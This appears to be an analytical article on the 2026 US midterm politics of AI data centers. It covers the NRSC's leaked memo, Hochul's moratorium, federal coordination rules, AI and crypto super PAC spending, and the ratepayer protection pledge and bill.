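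Some Republicans also acted in ways that are difficult to reverse. In May, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida signed a law that lets communities reject data centers and aims to keep other customers from paying the centers' costs. Byron Donalds, the congressman running to succeed him in November, took up DeSantis's position after facing criticism over donations from technology companies. Donalds then spent more than $2 million on a primary ad promising to "protect" Florida from data centers. "I've seen the polling," he told an audience in August, adding that leadership meant more than looking at polls. His change looks more opportunistic than DeSantis's law, but as governor he would have inherited the law either way.

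Democrats, including Brown, also changed course. The closest parallel to Abbott is Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who said in June 2025 that he was "proud" of a $20 billion Amazon data center investment. On 18 August 2026, while running for re-election, he signed an executive order that he called the "strictest guardrails in the nation" and said he had heard the people of Pennsylvania "loud and clear". He was soon running an ad calling his Republican challenger, Stacy Garrity, the "number one fan of data centers", while she attacked him over the same issue.

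Shapiro's order would effectively halt new projects that local officials opposed, though it stopped short of a moratorium, according to Aton and Marshall (2026) in *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers*. Developers could still get around some of it, as Spotlight PA's *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* (2026) explained. Judged by the same standard in August, there was little reason to call one governor sincere and the other a fraud, since both had courted the industry, faced opponents who were using the issue, and relied on executive action.

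Weigel suggested that both parties were "turning populist only in states where they're looking to take power back". Abbott and Shapiro don't fit that pattern well, since each already governed his state. Neither does Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, who in July issued the first statewide moratorium on building the largest data centers. Sitting governors were the most open to blame once electricity bills became a campaign issue, and they could change policy immediately. Events in Texas within two weeks gave more support to Weigel's doubt that the new agreement between the parties would last beyond November.

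By the end of the campaign, Shapiro's change was also drawing scrutiny, partly because he may run for president, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Will Josh Shapiro's Data Center Past Haunt his Political Future?* (2026). Pennsylvania may now get rules that last longer than his order. *Data Center Outrage Swept Pennsylvania Democrats Into Office. What Comes Next?* (Rizzo, 2026) reports that Democrats who won Republican seats in the state legislature on 3 November say they will make regulating data centers a priority in 2027.

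## Democratic politicians: an improper request and a campaign opportunity

Unlike Blaettler, who objected to what Republicans were telling voters, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York objected to what the NRSC had told the companies. She called its push for better messaging "tone deaf" and "wildly inappropriate", Axios reported. She also said that telling companies how to market their products was no job for government and "certainly not the United States Senate's role", according to Axios' *Hochul's business-friendly data center plan* (2026). Democrats in Ohio used the memo against Husted and were less concerned with whether the request was proper.

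### Whether the Senate was involved

Hochul was wrong to treat the NRSC's request as the Senate's. The NRSC is a party organization, not part of the Senate, and cannot pass laws or hold hearings. Senators are supposed to keep campaigning separate from their official work, and committees like the NRSC give them somewhere to campaign. Democrats have an equivalent, the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee (DSCC), and nobody would say a DSCC request for help from a labor union came from the Senate.

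She could have made a narrower objection. A senator chairs the NRSC, and the companies that received its advice knew that the senators it works for would vote on AI legislation. Those votes matter to AI companies, which had already spent millions of dollars on congressional races because of the dispute over regulation, according to ABC News. A warning from the NRSC that politicians would "not go near" the next data center could therefore sound like a threat.

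But the committee was predicting how officials across the country would react to a defeat in Ohio. The passages that reporters published contain no promise of friendly votes or threat of hostile ones. A serious charge of misusing office would require such a promise or threat, or the use of Senate staff and resources, and Hochul alleged neither in her published remarks. Her principle applies more directly to President Trump, who said at a White House event on the day of the leak that data centers "could use a little public relations help". He speaks for the government, although he was making an observation rather than instructing the companies.

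"Tone deaf" is the stronger half of her criticism. The NRSC wanted companies to change how Ohioans saw them, but many residents were objecting to things that publicity cannot change, such as electricity bills and water use. Still, the NRSC also wanted companies to explain "who pays," and a company would struggle to answer that well without actually paying.

### New York's moratorium

Hochul made these remarks five weeks after imposing New York's moratorium. In May, she had indicated that she was not interested in one and called the siting of data centers "a local decision for municipalities" (French, 2026, *New York's governor doesn't support statewide data center moratorium*).

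Her own party then pressured her. On 4 June the state legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which contained a one-year moratorium on certain permits. The vote was 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Four days later, *Democratic governors chafe as calls grow louder to reject data centers* (Tamborrino, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats were growing more critical of their party's moderate governors for backing data centers.

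On 14 July Hochul issued an executive order instead of signing the bill. It applies to data centers that draw at least 50 megawatts, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). For up to a year, the state's environmental agency will not issue discretionary permits to these projects unless it had already accepted their applications as complete. Hochul said the state would use the time to write rules protecting the environment and ratepayers, according to King's *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026).

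The legislature's bill is stricter. It covers projects above 20 megawatts, creates new electricity and water rate classes and requires public hearings before the state approves future permits, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). Hochul's staff said the bill raised complicated questions that needed more negotiation. Its sponsor, the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez, welcomed the order as a quick first step. But she had earlier wanted a three-year moratorium and was working to extend the one-year pause. She began touring the state, including Republican areas, to press Hochul to sign the bill, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*.

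A week after the order, Hochul also said she would seek a law ending state and local tax breaks for large data centers. "These are very successful, very profitable companies," she said, as quoted in E&E News' *Hochul goes after tax incentives for data centers*.

Contractors and the White House criticized the moratorium. The Long Island Contractors' Association said that "real work disappears" for crews building the projects' roads and power lines, according to WSHU's *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026). A White House official told Axios that Democrats wanted to "stifle innovation" and weaken the country's advantage over China. The NRSC gave its candidates almost the same argument a month later.

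Hochul still presents herself as friendly to business. She told Axios that Democrats should avoid demonizing companies and concentrate on protecting their constituents. She said her policy was not designed with politics in mind, but that she wanted Democrats to win and that they should embrace her approach if it helped. Her complaint about the memo, which a business lobbyist could also have made, fits that position. She thinks a state may set the terms on which a company can build, but that the company should decide how to promote itself.

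### How Brown and the Ohio party answered

Brown's campaign manager, Patrick Eisenhauer, told Downs that Husted had "led the charge to bring hundreds of data centers to Ohio" and was now worried about "his toxic record". The NRSC had called the industry's brand "toxic", and Eisenhauer applied the word to Husted's record. He also said that Husted was begging, although the NRSC wrote the memo and the published accounts do not show that Husted asked for it.

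Hochul thought politicians were giving companies orders, while Eisenhauer thought a politician was pleading with them for a rescue. The memo partly supports both, since the committee told the companies what to do and admitted that it could not manage without them. But only Eisenhauer's criticism was useful to the campaign, because Brown had spent the summer asking voters whom Husted was really working for. Eisenhauer presented the companies as Husted's patrons, whereas Hochul presented them as the injured party.

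Brown called Husted "the front guy on all these data centers, 200 in Ohio" in an interview for WCPO's *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried* (2026). He said Husted could have put guardrails in place while helping to run the state, and that Ohioans should not pay higher electric rates because "out-of-state corporations" had built there.

His numbers are imprecise. Earlier in August he had called Husted the "point man for these 230 or 240 new data centers" (Baidya, 2026, *Ohio's U.S. candidates recalibrate stance on data centers*). That may be a fair count for the whole state, but Husted cannot have brought them all, because Amazon was already investing in central Ohio, with Brown's support, before Husted became lieutenant governor. The criticism that Husted had years to impose conditions is stronger, because it does not depend on how many data centers he was responsible for.

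Ohio Democratic Party spokesman Tony Wen also focused on household costs, telling ABC News in response to the memo that voters would hold Husted accountable for higher utility bills. National Democrats were less prominent in the first reports. Axios, Downs and WCPO did not quote the DSCC, even though the memo came from its Republican counterpart.

WCPO reported that by 20 August Democrats were "already fundraising off the leaked memo", but it did not name the senders or quote the appeals. Campaigns often tell donors that an attack is working, and this time Republicans had said so in private. The NRSC's "dead heat" was also useful, because a tied race gives small donors more reason to contribute than the eight-point lead Fox News had found.

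Other Democrats saw an opening beyond Ohio. The pollster Zac McCrary said in the New York Times report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer that the issue could help the party in rural areas and small towns where Republicans had dominated, because it "does not immediately code as red or blue". Jim Manley, a Democratic strategist, mocked the argument about China, telling the Washington Examiner that every Republican should "lean in especially on the national security angle".

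### Why Ohio Democrats stopped short of a ban

Opposing data centers outright would have hurt Ohio Democrats with construction unions. At a crowded public hearing in Millersport the week of the memo, leaders of unions representing electricians, plumbers, carpenters and other workers said that data centers meant good jobs for their members, according to Signal Ohio. Residents groaned and pointed out that the union leaders had come from Columbus and would not have to breathe the fumes from the gas-fired power plant planned for the site. Brown needed votes from both groups, and he had hesitated to attack data centers at all until July because of the construction unions.

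Acton, the party's candidate for governor, tried to satisfy both. Her "conditional moratorium" would let developers build only if they agreed to cover all of their utility costs, meet the state's environmental standards and use only union labor.

Some local Democrats openly wanted the projects, but on better terms than Ohio had agreed to. Christopher Gibbs, who chairs the Shelby County Democratic Party, called Husted "a disaster on utility rates" at a rally reported by Hometown Stations, an Ohio broadcaster. He complained that Husted's "giveaway" had left small communities unable to "take advantage of data centers and all of the work that it provides".

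### Climate Power's memo

On 25 August, a week after the date of the NRSC's memo, Axios reported on a memo that Climate Power had sent to the DSCC, the Democratic National Committee and the party's committees for House and governors' races. The group also sent it to possible 2028 presidential candidates, whom senior adviser Jesse Lee described as "pretty much everybody that has been in the conversation".

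Climate Power recommended a main message, that Trump and Republicans had given AI data centers "a blank check" to raise bills, pollute the air and drain water supplies. It asked Democrats to unite around three principles:

- technology companies should pay their own way;
- data centers should run on clean energy;
- communities should have a "real say" and know how much water and energy a project will use.

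The NRSC had already recommended self-funded utilities and local votes to Republicans. The Republican version of local control is more demanding, at least on paper, because a local vote can stop a project, while a "real say" could mean a hearing that officials then ignore.

Clean energy is the principle that separates the two memos. A company can meet the NRSC's condition of keeping its costs off other customers' bills by building its own gas-fired plant. Signal Ohio reported that large technology companies were increasingly doing this, and residents in Millersport were fighting such a plan. A Democrat following Climate Power's advice could side with those residents, while a Republican following the NRSC's could support them only if the residents won a local vote.

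Both memos also described the other party by its least popular position. The NRSC contrasted its candidate with a Democrat who wanted to stop all construction. Climate Power wrote that "Trump owns the party's position", regardless of what individual Republicans said about accountability. Each contrast left out many of the candidates who were running. Axios noted that politicians in both parties often demanded that companies bear their own costs, as did the White House.

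### Sanders and the Democrats who want guardrails

The NRSC's description does fit Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont fairly well. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed a nationwide moratorium earlier in 2026 with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. Under their bill, construction could resume only after Congress passed AI safety legislation covering subjects from civil rights to consumer protection, according to Axios. Unlike Hochul's order, which expires after a year at most, the bill has no time limit, so the halt would continue if Congress never agreed on the legislation.

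On the day Hochul signed her order, Sanders noted that an idea once considered "radical" was becoming a reality. In August, commenting on campaigns to recall local officials who had approved data centers, he told The New York Times that politicians without "the guts to stand up to some large corporation" should not stay in office, as quoted by Common Dreams (2026).

Several Democratic candidates supported some kind of halt. Abdul El-Sayed, the Senate nominee in Michigan, called for state and federal moratoriums days before his primary. David Jolly, a candidate for governor of Florida, wanted to stop construction there until the state had studied its full effects. Others, including Crowley in Wisconsin and, after he changed course, Shapiro in Pennsylvania, preferred guardrails. Climate Power left the choice open. Lee said the party was broadly united on the three principles, but that unity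 is easier to achieve because they do not settle the hardest question, whether to halt construction.

That disagreement affects how a Democrat should judge the NRSC's request. If the companies had responded by paying all their own costs and building data centers only where residents voted for them, Crowley and Brown would each have had most of what they were asking for. These Democrats objected to the memo mainly because the NRSC asked the companies for better explanations, when they thought the companies needed to offer better terms.

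The same concessions would not produce the AI safety laws that Sanders wanted, so his reason for a moratorium would remain. Lawrence, the Michigan House candidate who also wanted a moratorium, told The New York Times, in the report that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that opposition to data centers was uniting "three-time Trump voters", environmentalists and people who did not usually vote, "because none of us trust Big Tech to do right by our communities". Voters who feel that way would probably doubt a company's promise to pay, however well it was explained.

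## The memo as a request for money

Hochul thought the NRSC should not be giving companies marketing advice. Other readers took the advice as a request for money. They disagreed about who was supposed to pay and for what, which matters because federal law lets AI companies spend without limit on some political advertising and forbids them to pay for other kinds.

### Who read it that way

Katie Harbath, who once worked at the NRSC, called the memo "a bat signal to outside groups" in a Substack post. Such groups include super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. In the post, quoted in Gizmodo's *Republicans Turn to Elon Musk and AI Super PACs for a Bailout*, Harbath also wrote that she had never seen anything like the memo. Since she is a former employee, her remark suggests the NRSC did not routinely send companies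 such warnings, at least while she was there.

Her main evidence was an unnamed Republican operative's complaint, which Axios published on 20 August, the day after the leak. The operative said that party groups had spent months raising money from technology companies while holding back resources that could help candidates survive the attacks. The operative pointed to the NRSC and said these groups should "stop trying to shake down these tech companies" and put the money they had already raised "into these elections".

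The operative's remarks support Harbath only in part. If the NRSC had been raising money from the industry for months, a memo that frightened the industry could help it raise more. But in the quoted remarks, the operative did not connect the memo with the fundraising. Harbath thought the NRSC was calling on outside groups to spend, while the operative wanted the party to spend what it had. "Shake down" also implies a threat, and the operative gave no example of one. Axios did not name the operative, so readers cannot tell whether the operative worked for a candidate who wanted the money.

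The operative had little faith in the companies' own advertising either. Their communications teams "don't know how to fight", the operative said, and were used to "fluffy ads and corporate media". Someone who believed that would naturally prefer the industry's money to go to campaigns.

Reading "between the lines", Gizmodo concluded that Republicans wanted the companies to "start spending big money" on repairing their image and on supporting Republicans. The New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer described only a plea for the industry to "finance an advertising campaign", with no mention of donations to the party.

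### What companies may pay for

Federal law bars national party committees such as the NRSC from accepting corporate contributions, as Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues explain in *NRSC v. FEC* (2026), a note from the law firm Skadden. So if the NRSC raised money "from" technology companies, as the operative put it, the lawful donors were the companies' executives and employees, or the political action committees (PACs) that companies set up to collect donations from staff.

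The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the limits on those donations. One person may give the NRSC $44,300 a year for general use, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for party committees*. The same person may also give $132,900 a year to each of two special accounts, one for the committee's headquarters and one for recounts and other legal proceedings. Super PACs have no such limits and may take money directly from companies.

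| Who buys the ad | Can companies fund it? | Limit on one person's donations | Can the buyer plan an ad naming Husted with his campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NRSC | No, but a company's PAC can usually give $15,000 a year | $44,300 a year for general use | Yes, without limit since 30 June 2026 |
| A super PAC | Yes, without limit | None | No |
| An AI company | Yes, without limit | Does not apply | No |

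The last column depends on the rule against coordination, set out in *What is a “coordinated communication”?* in the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations. The FEC applies three tests to an ad. First, someone other than the candidate or party must have paid for it. Second, it must have a certain kind of content, such as naming a Senate candidate and running in the candidate's state in the 90 days before an election. Third, the party or candidate must have been involved in one of several ways. The simplest is that the payer made the ad at the party's "request or suggestion", even if the two sides never reached an agreement.

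If an ad meets all three tests, the FEC treats the payment as a contribution to the party committee, according to the FEC's *Communications coordinated with a party committee*. A company cannot legally make that contribution.

The NRSC dated its memo 77 days before the election, inside the 90-day period. It could still have openly asked a cloud company to run an ad in Ohio explaining that it pays for the power its data centers use. The company could have spent any amount on the ad, because an ad that mentions no candidate or party would not meet the content test. Adding a line thanking Senator Husted for his bill on electricity costs would make the ad an illegal corporate contribution.

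A separate rule limits what the NRSC may ask for. National party committees, including congressional campaign committees, must not "solicit, receive, or direct to another person" money outside the federal limits and prohibitions, according to eCFR's *National Party Committees*. They also may not solicit any funds for most tax-exempt groups that spend money on federal elections. The NRSC would therefore have taken a serious legal risk if it had written to AI companies asking for large corporate donations to a friendly super PAC.

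### The Supreme Court ruling

Seven weeks before the memo, the NRSC won a Supreme Court case that made donations to it more valuable. The committee had sued in 2022 over the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its candidates. JD Vance, then running for the Senate seat that Husted was now defending, was among the other plaintiffs. The Court struck down the limits on 30 June 2026, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026).

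Until then, a national party could spend only a set amount on ads it planned with a nominee. The limit was $65,300 for most House candidates, and the Senate limit varied with the state's voting-age population. The Court had upheld such limits in 2001, partly to stop donors from gaining undue influence over officeholders. It now held that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of contributions for official acts, or the appearance of it. The Court thought contribution limits, disclosure rules and rules against earmarking already did enough to prevent that.

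After the ruling, the NRSC could pay for as many Husted ads as it could afford and plan them all with his campaign, while super PACs still could not plan their ads with him. Hong and colleagues expected this to make parties more attractive to donors but doubted that super PACs would lose much, since a party can take only a limited sum from each person. The Senate Leadership Fund's super PAC eventually spent $80.3 million against Brown. To raise that much for its general account, the NRSC would have needed about 1,800 people to give the yearly maximum.

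The rules against earmarking are a further obstacle. If a donor to a party knows that a substantial part of the donation will go to help a particular candidate, it can count toward the $3,500 that a person may give that candidate for each election. An AI executive who read a memo about Ohio and sent the NRSC a large check to save Husted could have broken that limit.

The ruling also strengthens the operative's question about what the party was waiting for, because by August no legal limit prevented the NRSC from spending its entire general account on ads made with its endangered candidates.

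### The words of the memo

In the passages that reporters published, the NRSC did not ask for a donation, name a sum or mention a super PAC. In the extracts that Axios printed first, it told the companies to explain data centers to Ohioans. It also wrote that campaigns and party committees could not repair the industry's brand, whereas a fundraiser would normally claim that the committee could fix the problem with more money.

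The missing request is weak evidence that the NRSC did not want money, though. The committee would have left it out if it wanted only better explanations, but the rule on soliciting would also have required it to do so if it hoped companies would fund a super PAC.

Other parts of the memo fit Harbath's reading better. The NRSC told the companies that Brown's three ads amounted to "more than a month's worth of messaging". It also said its own polling found the data center message "significantly more effective" than traditional ones. These details would help a group decide how much airtime to buy, but they are of little use to a company working out how to explain its water use. The committee may have included them only to prove that the danger was real.

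The claim of a "dead heat" would also have helped attract money. Polling only likely voters would probably not have produced that result, because Brown's lead in the Fox News poll widened to ten points among people who said they would definitely vote, as Gizmodo noted.

Harbath's metaphor implies a signal that everyone can see, but the NRSC sent its memo privately. Axios did not say who gave it the memo, and the source could have been a recipient at a company who disliked the tone. Whoever leaked it, publication could have helped the party, because two of the tests for coordination do not apply when the important information came from a public source. Those tests cover a party's involvement in decisions about an ad and its discussions with whoever pays for it. A super PAC that learned from Axios how well Brown's ads were working would therefore be legally safer than one that learned it from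 the NRSC. The "request or suggestion" test has no such exception, so publication would not have excused an ad that the NRSC had asked someone to make.

The New York Times's reading needs the least guesswork of those that involve money. The NRSC wanted voters' perceptions fixed "quickly", eleven weeks before the election, and companies could hardly reach millions of Ohioans in that time without buying ads. The committee could also lawfully ask for such a campaign, as long as the ads didn't mention candidates or parties. Gizmodo's claim that the companies were also supposed to support Republicans is plausible given the sender, but nothing in the published text directly supports it.

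### The money available in August

The industry and its investors could certainly afford to help. Gizmodo collected these national figures at the time of the leak:

- American companies had spent a record $517 million on the midterms, according to Reuters, with AI, cryptocurrency and other technology firms driving the total.
- Leading the Future, an AI-affiliated super PAC, had raised at least $140 million.
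- Elon Musk reportedly planned to spend about $200 million, up from at least $100 million in reports from July.
- The AI company Anthropic had donated $40 million to a nonprofit called Public First Action, which reportedly had $100 million to spend.

These sums mix money raised, spent and promised, so adding them together would be misleading. They also do not show how much anyone meant to spend in Ohio. Gizmodo itself doubted that money would be enough, and pointed out that Musk and his super PACs spent around $20 million on a Wisconsin judicial election in 2025 and lost.

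Spending on ads that mention data centers was much smaller. *Voters are fed up with data centers*, an NPR report reprinted by MPR News, used figures from the advertising tracker AdImpact to find that campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on such ads since January. The total covers races for governor, the House and the Senate up to August. Mentions of data centers were rare in January but reached 62 in June and about 164 in August.

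Spending on ads supporting Republicans came to over $22 million, and spending on ads supporting Democrats came to more than $21 million. The Democratic money paid for 127 ads and the Republican money for 67. More than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where the race for governor alone accounted for $12.8 million. Most of the ads in that race attacked Burt Jones, a Republican who lost his party's runoff in June, which means that much of the Republican total was spent on a contest among Republicans.

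Senate races accounted for about $5.3 million of the total, roughly an eighth. Husted had run none of these ads, so any paid reply to Brown on the subject was left to others.

The content of the ads casts doubt on whether the industry could buy relief by donating to Republicans. NPR found that both parties were making largely the same argument, that data centers get too many tax breaks, raise electricity bills and need restraint. An AI executive who gave to a Republican group in the summer of 2026 might have helped pay for an ad attacking data centers. The companies did not run that risk with advertising they controlled themselves.

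### Spending after the leak

The first large response to become public was a campaign for data centers in battleground states. The advocacy group Build American AI announced it on 31 August, twelve days after the leak, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The group argued that the United States should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment.

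It was also starting a super PAC, Building the Future, to support state and federal candidates who shared its aims and oppose those who did not. But for the time being it was concentrating on issues and "not specific races", and it planned to expand the campaign as state legislatures drafted bills for 2027. An organization trying to rescue Husted would have had little reason to plan past November. The group may also have started planning before the memo, since Axios had reported on 19 August that technology companies were already scrambling to assemble media campaigns.

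The cryptocurrency industry put far more money into the Ohio Senate race. *In Ohio, Crypto Revenge Spending Runs Into a Data Center Backlash* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that the industry's super PAC, Fairshake, announced in September that it would spend $30 million against Brown, and that the figure had passed $55 million by late October. That was more than all the campaigns and groups in NPR's analysis spent on data center ads nationwide from January to August.

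Fairshake's backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also invests in AI, so the two industries share some donors. But Fairshake had its own reasons to oppose Brown. Senate Democrats had voted down a bill that the cryptocurrency industry wanted, and Brown would probably have had a large role in overseeing digital assets if elected. Fairshake had also spent $40 million in the 2024 race that Brown lost, and it probably would have opposed him again even without a memo about data centers.

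Husted depended heavily on outside groups. His campaign had raised $19.9 million by 22 October, while Brown's had raised $68.4 million by 14 October, according to Semblen's *Ohio Senate 2026 ads*, an advertising tracker that uses FEC reports. Outside groups had reported spending $168.8 million against Brown and $67.8 million in support of Husted, about $237 million in all. Groups on Brown's side had reported spending about $124 million, most of it against Husted.

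These totals cover the whole race, including the months before the memo, and do not separate donors by industry. The Senate Leadership Fund's super PAC was the largest spender named, and an AI company or executive could have given it any amount. Some of the money that helped Husted may have come from people who had read the memo, but the totals do not show how much, or whether those donors would have given anyway.

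Some of the money from groups concerned with AI went to another Ohio race or to opposing Husted. Super PACs backed by Anthropic were spending heavily on a House race in the state, as Houghtaling reported in *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race Is Really* (2026). In the Senate race, Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favors AI regulation, spent $2.5 million on ads against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to Gold's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (23 October 2026). Even if most of that money was spent against Husted, it was far less than Fairshake was spending to support him.

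Visible support from the industry could also have hurt Husted. In Texas, Hinojosa and the Democratic Senate candidate, James Talarico, were already accusing their Republican opponents of taking donations from data center interests while backing the industry's expansion. Brown similarly tied money from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, to data centers. At a rally in Toledo, about 20 miles from a site where Meta was building a data center, he told supporters that a "crypto/data center crowd" had promised $30 million to defeat him, then warned that their electric rates would go up.

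## How the NRSC, other Republicans and the AI industry replied

The NRSC does not appear to have publicly explained or defended its memo. Neither the committee nor Husted's team answered WCPO's request for comment, and ABC News, which had its own copy of the memo, quoted no spokesperson for either. Husted's spokeswoman told Downs that data centers should remain "a local decision", but that does not show what Husted thought of the memo.

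Silence probably suited both the NRSC and Husted, because the committee could not easily disown its own words and Husted had little to gain from discussing a memo that described a political liability for him. Other Republicans said a great deal about data centers over the next six weeks, but they disagreed about whether the industry had explained itself badly, offered communities bad terms or done nothing wrong.

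### The ratepayer protection pledge

Many of the Republican replies relied on the ratepayer protection pledge. Trump (2026), in *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*, announced on 4 March that seven leading technology companies had accepted it. They were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, according to POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. The companies promised to:

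- build, bring or buy the new power supply that their data centers need;
- pay for all the new lines and other delivery equipment that serve those data centers;
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them "whether they use the electricity or not";
- invest in local communities and work with grid operators to make the grid more reliable.

The third promise deals with a risk that households would otherwise carry. A utility may spend years building lines for a data center that then closes or uses less power than its owner expected. If the company pays only for the electricity it uses, the utility has to recover the rest of its spending from other customers.

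Trump declared the pledge national policy but named no agency to check whether companies kept it and set no penalty for breaking it. Matt Garman, Amazon's cloud computing chief, said in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) that the company was "proud to have signed".

On 23 July Trump expanded the pledge to 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, according to *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026). Adding utilities made the pledge more practical, since technology companies cannot set their own electricity rates, but it remained nonbinding. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, complained that companies that had signed were opposing state efforts "to force them to deliver on their promises".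 He was referring to California, where the industry was fighting a bill to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. A company can have good reasons to dislike a bill's details, but its promise is harder to believe if it resists enforcement.

The White House sometimes described the pledge as if it were a law. Its spokesman Davis Ingle said in a statement to Mitchell that Trump was "requiring data centers to pay for their own power, water, and utilities" (*Can Trump Save Public Perception of Data Centers?*, 2026). Trump's proclamation requires nothing of the companies and does not mention water.

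Some Republicans wanted to go further. Senator Katie Britt of Alabama told Everett (2026, *Britt*) that Congress should turn the pledge into law. Husted was already trying to write part of it into law.

### Husted's bill in the Senate

Husted introduced his bill on 16 July, according to Jones (2026), in *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions*. That was a month before the memo and a few days before Brown released two of his three ads on data centers. The bill would create a federal standard under which very large users of electricity pay the full extra cost of the power plants and lines that utilities build for them. Supporters meant the standard to cover data centers with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more, among others.

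States would have to consider the standard but could reject it. They would have one year to begin considering it and two years to finish, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). WCPO's report that the bill would "encourage" states was therefore more accurate than ABC News's, which described states as setting new standards.

The House passed its version, the Ratepayer Protection Act, by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September. The next day Husted asked the Senate to approve it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected because the standard was optional, and asked the Senate to pass his own bill with compulsory requirements instead. Ohio's other Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, objected to that.

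| Measure | Who would pay for grid upgrades | Can anyone refuse? | Outcome by the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer protection pledge | Companies that sign | Yes, and signers face no penalty for breaking it | More than 300 signers |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Large users, in states that adopt the standard | Yes, any state can | Passed the House; blocked in the Senate |
| Heinrich's bill | Large users everywhere, who would get reliable transmission service in exchange | No | Blocked in the Senate |

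Republican leaders tried again on 30 September to take up the House bill, but the 57–43 Senate vote fell three short of the 60 needed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Four Democrats voted yes, so all 53 Republicans must have too.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune accused Democrats of blocking the bill only to deny Republicans a win before the election. Almost every House Democrat had voted for the same text, which supports his claim, but the bill was also easy to vote for because it lets every state say no. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless" and said Democrats wanted data centers to cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim".

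There is a serious argument for leaving the decision to states, since their regulators already divide a utility's costs among its customers. Husted went further, telling the Senate that the bill was "the only path that we can take today that will lower electricity prices". The bill dealt with who pays for new equipment, so it might have prevented some increases, but it would not have lowered anyone's electricity bill. States could also have taken until late 2028 to decide.

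Husted's speech on 17 September was franker about his aim. He said that if people believed every data center raised their bills, communities would reject projects, and "construction will slow and China will gain ground". Like the NRSC in private, Husted was recommending a restriction to keep the industry building. He stated this aim on the Senate floor, so it is hard to accuse him of hiding it.

But Husted's motives were partly electoral. Senate Republicans took up the bill at his request and hoped it would improve their chances in November, according to *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*, a Reuters report reprinted by KSL. Talking Points Memo's *The Ohio Republican Begging the Senate to Help Him* contrasted the bill with the ribbon-cutting ceremonies he led for data centers as lieutenant governor. In February 2019 he welcomed a $600 million Google data center as "great news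 for our state". The bill did not address Brown's complaint that Husted could have set conditions then.

### Trump and the party's leaders

Trump had told the industry to improve its image well before the NRSC did. When he expanded the pledge in July, he told executives and governors, "You have to convince your community." Hochul's objection applies better to that remark than to the memo, because the remark was an instruction from the president.

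On the day of the leak, Trump said that data centers could use some "public relations help". He also said that any mayor or governor should want a data center for the jobs and taxes, and that places that refused would be "left behind". Fortune noted that no candidate in a competitive race was using that message.

Party officials did not ask candidates to use it. On 27 August the Washington Examiner reported that they were urging candidates to adapt their positions to local concerns, such as power bills or water. One Republican official said the issue "could become a problem" if candidates handled it badly, a much milder warning than the NRSC gave the companies nine days earlier.

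Four days later Trump made that harder by writing on Truth Social that communities that turned data centers away were choosing to be "backwards and poor". He called the industry the "Golden Goose" and wrote that China "could not be happier" to see towns refuse it (Gioino, 2026, *Trump calls data center opponents 'backwards and poor'*). The NRSC had wanted someone to explain why a community should want a data center. Trump did so, but he insulted the people he needed to persuade, including much of his own party, since most Republicans opposed having one in their area.

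Vice President Vance and Thune both took a softer line the same day. Vance said that "probably 99% of the backlash" came from places where a data center meant higher utility bills, and that data centers should be "putting power back into the grid". He was conceding that residents had a real grievance, but his figure is far too high. Far more opponents in Gallup's survey had mentioned water and energy use than the cost of bills, so lower bills would leave much of the opposition in place.

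Thune told a South Dakota television station that data centers should provide their own power and "shouldn't be going places where there isn't support for them at the local level", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Thune Tries to Carve Out Lane for GOP on Data Centers*. This was close to the position the NRSC had recommended to candidates. The bill Thune brought to a vote a month later covered only the power supply and gave communities no say over where companies build. Talking Points Memo also reported that the Trump administration was pushing rules that would make it harder for local governments to get public input on data centers.

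Others blamed the companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 2 September that the industry had done a "terrible job of explaining themselves", nearly the same words Husted had used in July. Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist, agreed but also objected to the companies' conduct, telling Mitchell that they had tried "to muscle local communities", especially in the rural areas where Trump is most popular.

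Talcott reported in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (2026) that by 10 September a member of the Republican National Committee, the party's national governing body, had broken with Trump on data centers. Trump kept his position, saying of the backlash on 14 September, "I'm telling you, it's all a hoax." Reason (2026) quoted an unnamed source who had told The Washington Post that Trump "just personally cares about this topic" and that nobody could change his mind.

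### Fabrizio's script

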